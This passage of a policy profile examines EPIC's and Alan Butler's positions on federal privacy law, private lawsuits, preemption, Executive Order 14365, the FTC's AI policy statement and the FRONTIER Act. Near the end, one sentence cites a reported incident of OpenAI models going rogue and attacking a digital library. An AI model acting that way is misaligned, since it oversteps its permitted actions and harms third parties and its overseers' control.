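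Butler wanted a tighter standard for sensitive data. Companies could collect and use it only when strictly necessary for the service, would need a person's explicit consent for uses such as sharing it with someone else, and could not sell it. He counted location, biometric and genetic data as sensitive, along with ordinary purchases when a company uses them to infer something like a person's health or religion.

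Health data was one example of why Butler considered existing law inadequate. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mostly covers health care providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that process their claims, though many people assume it also covers whatever they type into a health app. Butler cited a 2022 investigation by the news organizations The Markup and STAT, which found that 49 of 50 telehealth companies were sharing personal data, sometimes including health information, with large technology companies.

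He also wanted Congress to ban targeted advertising based on tracking people across websites over time, but not advertising itself. He argued that the ban would help small businesses, because the trackers they install send their customers' data to advertising companies, which can use it to promote competitors. Paul Martino, who represented retailers and other small businesses at the hearing, also complained about dependence on large technology companies. But Martino defended loyalty programs, which use purchase histories with the customer's agreement. Butler's rule would probably allow most of these programs, since the customer has asked for the discounts.

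### Who should be able to sue

Butler wanted three levels of enforcement: a federal agency, state officials, and the people whose data a company has misused. Those people would need a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under a law without waiting for the government. He argued that so many companies collect data that one agency, or even 50 states, could not police them all, and that companies will ignore a law if they think nobody will catch them.

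Federal law already has such rights. The Video Privacy Protection Act, at issue in the Nickelodeon case that Butler argued, sets damages of $2,500. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people recover up to $500 for each unlawful telemarketing call. His strongest example was a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data that lets individuals sue. A lawsuit under that law led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its face database to private companies.

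Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, preferred government enforcement. He contrasted Texas's $1.4 billion settlement with Google with the $95 million that Apple had agreed to pay consumers in a California privacy suit, about a third of which would go to lawyers. Martino warned of "gotcha lawsuits" against small businesses trying to comply. He preferred state laws that give a company notice of a violation and time to fix it before the government can impose a penalty.

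The Texas settlement is awkward for Butler, who had said that states where only the attorney general can sue see little enforcement. But it involved one large office and one very large company, so it doesn't show whether enforcement would reach the thousands of smaller firms that trade in data. Martino's concern is easier to accommodate, because Congress could exempt small companies from private suits, or let them correct honest mistakes, while keeping the right to sue data brokers.

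Part of Butler's argument is weak, too. He said that individuals are in the best position to spot violations, but much of his testimony was about how little people can learn about what happens to their data. In practice, researchers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers are more likely to discover violations, and the right to sue lets someone act on what they find. Standing would be another obstacle in federal court, as EPIC had learned in its drone case. Even if Congress gives people a right to sue, they will find it hard to show an injury when a company has merely passed their data along. State courts set their own standing rules, so a statute that allowed suits there would be more useful.

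The senators asked Butler mostly about notice and consent and how federal law should treat the states, and did not ask him about private lawsuits.

### A floor or a ceiling

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Butler wanted a federal privacy law to set a floor, a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a ceiling, which would forbid them from protecting people more strongly. He thought ordinary conflict preemption would be enough, meaning that a state rule would give way only if it conflicted with the federal one.

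Martino argued for a single national law. He said a person can travel from the Capitol to two states in about 20 minutes, and her privacy rights change on the way. State privacy laws usually depend on where the customer lives, so a small shop that sells online may have to follow many of them, and they keep changing. Goodloe thought state laws were still remarkably similar but doubted this would last, since states had begun amending them. She wanted a federal law to make the rules consistent without weakening existing protections. Thayer said that the broader a federal law is, the more it needs to preempt state law, particularly on basic definitions and consumer rights.

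Butler replied that most businesses just want to know what the rules are. If Congress set a high enough standard, he said, a company that met it would already satisfy most state laws, and states would have little reason to pass new ones until technology changed. This is plausible if the federal law is as strict as Maryland's, because nearly every other state requires less. Under a weak federal law, states would keep adding their own rules, and businesses would still face the patchwork that Martino described. Even a strong law would not guarantee that the rules stay the same, because Butler wants to leave states free to change them.

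Butler also argued from history. When Senator Adam Schiff of California asked him for examples of federal privacy laws that set floors, he named nine, including the wiretapping, video rental and credit reporting statutes. The pattern is real but less uniform than his list suggests. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets states go further in some areas but bars them from regulating others, including many duties of the companies that supply credit data. Both of the federal bills whose enforcement system he praised would also have displaced most general state privacy laws. Butler wanted to keep their enforcement provisions but drop that part of the compromise.

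Schiff gave the example of a California law that would let residents, from January 2026, use a single web page to ask more than 500 data brokers to delete their data. A federal ceiling could end that system even if the federal law offered nothing similar. Butler praised California's approach because it addresses the problem he had found in Virginia, where people must send a separate request to each company.

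Butler offered to supplement the record with his list of laws, which was already in his written testimony. The official record lists written answers from Goodloe, Thayer and Martino to follow-up questions, but none from him.

Even a bill that satisfied Butler on preemption would have to settle which companies it should bind, and Martino and Goodloe disagreed about that too. State laws place most duties on the business that decides why to collect data, such as a shop, and fewer on the technology company that handles the data for it. Goodloe defended this division, but Martino said a small shop has no real control over a giant technology supplier and should not carry more of the responsibility. According to Martino, large technology companies had withheld support from the 2022 bill until its drafters removed suppliers from the data minimization rule.

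Butler told the senators that states were moving toward the kind of law he favored. Ten had introduced bills with strong data minimization rules that year, and none had passed a law on the industry's model. But the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, reported that no state passed a new comprehensive privacy law of any kind in 2025, so the bills Butler preferred had stalled too. Nine states did amend existing laws. Oregon, for instance, banned the sale of precise location data.

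EPIC also continued to press Congress. In April 2025, according to EPIC, it advised a privacy working group set up by the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee to improve on the state laws and not copy Virginia's or Connecticut's. It planned to focus more on the states in 2026. When it announced the new directors that January, EPIC said it would expand its policy and enforcement work there. The four new advisers it named in June included Ashkan Soltani, the first head of California's privacy agency (EPIC, 2026).

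## AI accountability and the dispute over state AI laws

EPIC was in court over AI policy before Butler took charge. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defense and security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and the other 14 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. According to EPIC's case page, the commission had more than 100 briefings and no public meetings in its first year. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for notice of its meetings, got neither, and sued in September 2019.

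The dispute was about which open-government laws apply to a temporary advisory body. FOIA applies to agencies and covers only records that already exist. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. The government argued that the commission was not an agency, so FOIA did not apply. When it lost that point, it argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee.

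Judge Trevor McFadden rejected both arguments. In December 2019 he ruled that Congress had set up the commission as an "establishment in the executive branch," a category listed in FOIA. When the government asked him not to read the statute literally, he compared it to a stranger offering candy to a child, a line that EPIC reprinted in *VICTORY* (2019). In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, June 2020), he held that the commission also had to obey FACA, because FOIA covers existing records and FACA covers future meetings. EPIC lost its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines an agency more narrowly. McFadden found that the commission lacked the substantial independent authority that definition requires.

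The rulings opened the commission's meetings and led to regular releases of records until early 2021. The records included an internal report on China that called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI. The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems, but none of the binding limits on AI use that EPIC had urged. The two sides settled that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

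Rotenberg and John Davisson, not Butler, were EPIC's lawyers in the case, according to the June opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Butler had been interim head for less than six weeks when McFadden issued the opinion, and he was executive director by the time of the settlement.

Butler's colleagues also did most of EPIC's later research on AI. Grant Fergusson and several co-authors wrote *Generating Harms*, EPIC's two-part report on generative AI. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites the report for a list of dangers, including fraud, impersonation, job discrimination and threats to national security.

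### Executive Order 14365

Butler's own writing on AI instead addresses who may regulate it. In 2025 Congress twice declined to stop the states from doing so. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, under which states that did not comply would lose federal funding, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). In the fall, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to attach a version to the annual defense bill, but that also failed. Opponents included prominent Republican governors.

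On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. Trump's advisers were to draft a national framework for Congress that would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

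Butler called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now" in a statement that Smalley reported for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. A few days later, he went through the order in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) and argued that almost none of it could stop a state from making laws.

His main legal point is sound, because preemption requires a valid federal law and an executive order is only an instruction to the president's own officials. An agency can override state law by regulation, but only if Congress gave it the power to regulate that subject. Congress had not passed an AI law that the president or the agencies could enforce against the states.

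People who wanted a national standard mostly conceded this. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance welcomed the goal of a single framework in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025), but said that responsibility ultimately fell on Congress. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn told clients that it expected the order to have limited practical effect in the short and medium term and that companies should keep planning for state laws.

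Butler's case against the order is convincing on the FCC, whose authority covers certain kinds of communications providers and not AI developers. Twenty-three state attorneys general from both parties also told the FCC that it lacked the power, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain from Preempting State AI Laws*. He is less convincing on broadband money. He reasoned that the Commerce Department probably could not impose the condition alone, because Cruz had needed a bill to impose a similar one, but legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about it. The order also applied the condition only as far as federal law allows.

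Butler overstated his case on the task force. He wrote that the United States has neither standing nor a legal basis to sue over existing state laws, so the Justice Department would most likely join lawsuits that companies had brought. But the federal government does sue states over their laws, as it did in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), when the Supreme Court struck down most of the provisions it reviewed in an Arizona immigration law. The government won that case because Congress had legislated on immigration in detail. The task force's main difficulty is that it has no comparable AI statute to rely on.

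One of the grounds in the order is that courts can strike down a state law that interferes too much with interstate commerce, even if Congress has not passed a statute. The argument has some appeal because AI developers sell the same model everywhere. It became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

### The White House framework and Colorado's retreat

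On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for Congress, in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." EPIC responded the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler's constitutional argument does not apply to a recommendation to Congress, which can displace state law, so EPIC had to argue that the proposal was bad policy.

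Colorado, meanwhile, gave up much of its 2024 AI Act, the law that the administration disliked most. The act tried to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," or unfair treatment by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump's order had named it as a law that might force models to give false results, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On May 14, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice. EPIC objected that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

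Colorado's retreat shows a limit in Butler's argument. A president cannot cancel a state law but can make it expensive to defend, and a legislature may weaken the law before a court rules on it. It is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced Colorado, where companies had also objected to the original act, but the rewrite left the government's legal claims against the 2024 law untested.

### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

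The administration made its most developed legal argument on July 1, when the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC admits that Section 5 of the FTC Act, the act's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, does not expressly displace any state law, but argues that it implicitly displaces state laws that conflict with it.

For example, an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and expects the system's best estimate of who will do the job well. The developer worries that a state will hold it liable if the rankings disadvantage a racial group, so it adjusts them without telling the employer. In the FTC's view, the developer has deceived the employer by pursuing a goal the employer did not ask for, and complying with state law is no excuse. Under the FTC's theory, a state law that requires such deception therefore conflicts with Section 5 and has no effect.

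However, the developer could tell the employer about the adjustment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would accept truthful disclosure if it is prominent and lasting and not buried in the terms of service. A developer that disclosed the adjustment this way could obey both laws. To show a conflict, the FTC would need to identify a state law that forbids disclosure or makes honest disclosure impossible, and it has not done so.

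The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reached a similar conclusion, which carries extra weight because ICLE favors uniform federal AI policy and shares the FTC's worry about excessive state regulation. ICLE tested the proposal against the established kinds of implied preemption. One applies when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, but states have always had consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act. Another applies when it is impossible to obey both state and federal law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, state law required generic drug makers to strengthen their warning labels while federal law barred them from changing the labels on their own. ICLE knew of no state AI law that put a company in that position.

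A state law could also be preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden adjustments more likely, because they push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is probably the government's best argument, since it does not depend on a direct contradiction between state and federal law. But courts have grown wary of preemption based on a statute's general purpose, and a law that gives some companies a reason to deceive their customers is very different from one that requires them to. A policy statement is also only guidance, so judges would owe it little deference.

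Butler had predicted much of this in December, when he wrote that no state law requires changes to truthful outputs and that the FTC Act would not override such a law if one existed. The second point is too strong, because Section 5 would give the FTC a strong claim if a state did order companies to deceive their customers.

Sara Geoghegan and Caroline Kraczon signed EPIC's July 31 comments, which cite Butler's op-ed. They argued that only Congress can preempt state AI laws and that consumers expect companies to follow the law. They also argued that discrimination by AI systems is itself likely illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. For example, a biased tenant-screening system can keep an applicant from getting an apartment, and the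 applicant has no say in which system the landlord uses. The FTC had taken a similar view in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, saying that the company's facial recognition system had especially harmed women and people of color.

EPIC's argument about unfairness is stronger than its argument about consumer expectations. An employer may assume that a developer obeys the law without knowing that the developer has changed the rankings, and the FTC is concerned about that ignorance. EPIC also described the FTC as threatening companies simply for complying with state law, which omits the option of disclosure.

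The State Attorneys General (2026) also attacked the FTC's premise, writing that it wrongly treats AI outputs as inherently neutral and reliable. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, pointed out that the FTC's recent AI cases do not appear to have produced a decision on the merits, so the agency, unlike in its older policy statements, had no settled law to summarize.

The proposal may influence state legislatures and companies even if its legal theory fails. NetChoice, a technology trade group, urged the FTC to use the final statement and its public remarks to deter state legislatures from adding rules that NetChoice considers unnecessary. A company choosing between a state penalty and a federal investigation may also not want to wait for a court to rule on the theory.

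### The argument for one standard

A national standard may have merit even though Trump lacked the power to impose one. In his order, he argued that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups in particular and could cause the United States to lose its lead over rival countries. ICLE added that badly designed rules can deprive consumers of useful information and weaken competition. State laws also face a democratic objection: a developer that cannot easily build a different model for each state may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so legislators in California can end up making rules for people in Texas who never voted for them.

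Butler answered that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws, and that they have spent heavily to influence state politics. This is a fair reply to the largest developers, but it does not address start-ups with no compliance department. EPIC pointed out that most state bills are narrow and deal with subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots for children and digital literacy. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and EPIC says that over 80 percent of the AI bills introduced did not become law. Those numbers make the patchwork of state laws look smaller, though companies still have to track bills that eventually fail.

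Butler's better argument was that Cruz and Trump wanted to block state AI laws before Congress had agreed on anything to replace them. He thought that regulators of a complicated technology should start small and learn from what works, which states can do separately. A mistake in a single federal rule would affect the whole country. A moratorium without a federal rule would end the states' experiments and still leave companies without a national standard.

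Butler also feared for state laws that have little to do with AI. In December 2025 a House committee was considering children's privacy and online safety bills that would block any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Nearly every rule for technology companies relates to how they use data or design their products, so he worried that courts would strike down state privacy laws along with the laws Congress meant to block.

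### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

*EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes a message Butler sent to supporters after Democrats won the House in November 2026. He said the election proved that EPIC's work had paid off, because voters had data brokers, surveillance, AI chatbots and children's safety in mind. An advocacy group has an interest in reading an election that way, and the result alone does not show why people voted as they did. Butler also expected a wave of new bills and hearings after years of relative quiet, and said EPIC would educate new members and promote its model legislation to protect children online.

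The leading AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is much narrower than the moratorium. According to Broadband Breakfast, Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases of AI, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems.

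The states' power under the bill would depend heavily on who counts as a developer. A company that further trains another firm's model on its own data and sells the result as a hiring tool is arguably both a developer and a user. If courts called it a developer, states would have less power over it than the bill's exceptions suggest.

The bill's subject overlaps only partly with Butler's published concerns. His December op-ed mentions "future risks" but does not discuss catastrophic harm or humans losing control of AI. EPIC's comments to the FTC come closer to these subjects, citing a July 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's models had gone rogue and attacked a digital library.

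On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would replace the bill's limit on state laws with a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Butler had recommended the same approach for privacy law in his 2025 testimony. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and a state required reports within three, Section 9(b) could block the state's rule, while Trahan's proposal would preserve it.

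A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might allow 30 days for reporting but require reports on many more kinds of incident. Someone would have to decide whether that law is more protective overall, and a developer might not know which deadline applied until a court ruled. Broadband Breakfast asked who should decide, and whether the test would satisfy EPIC, before a December 1 panel on federal preemption that listed Butler as a speaker.
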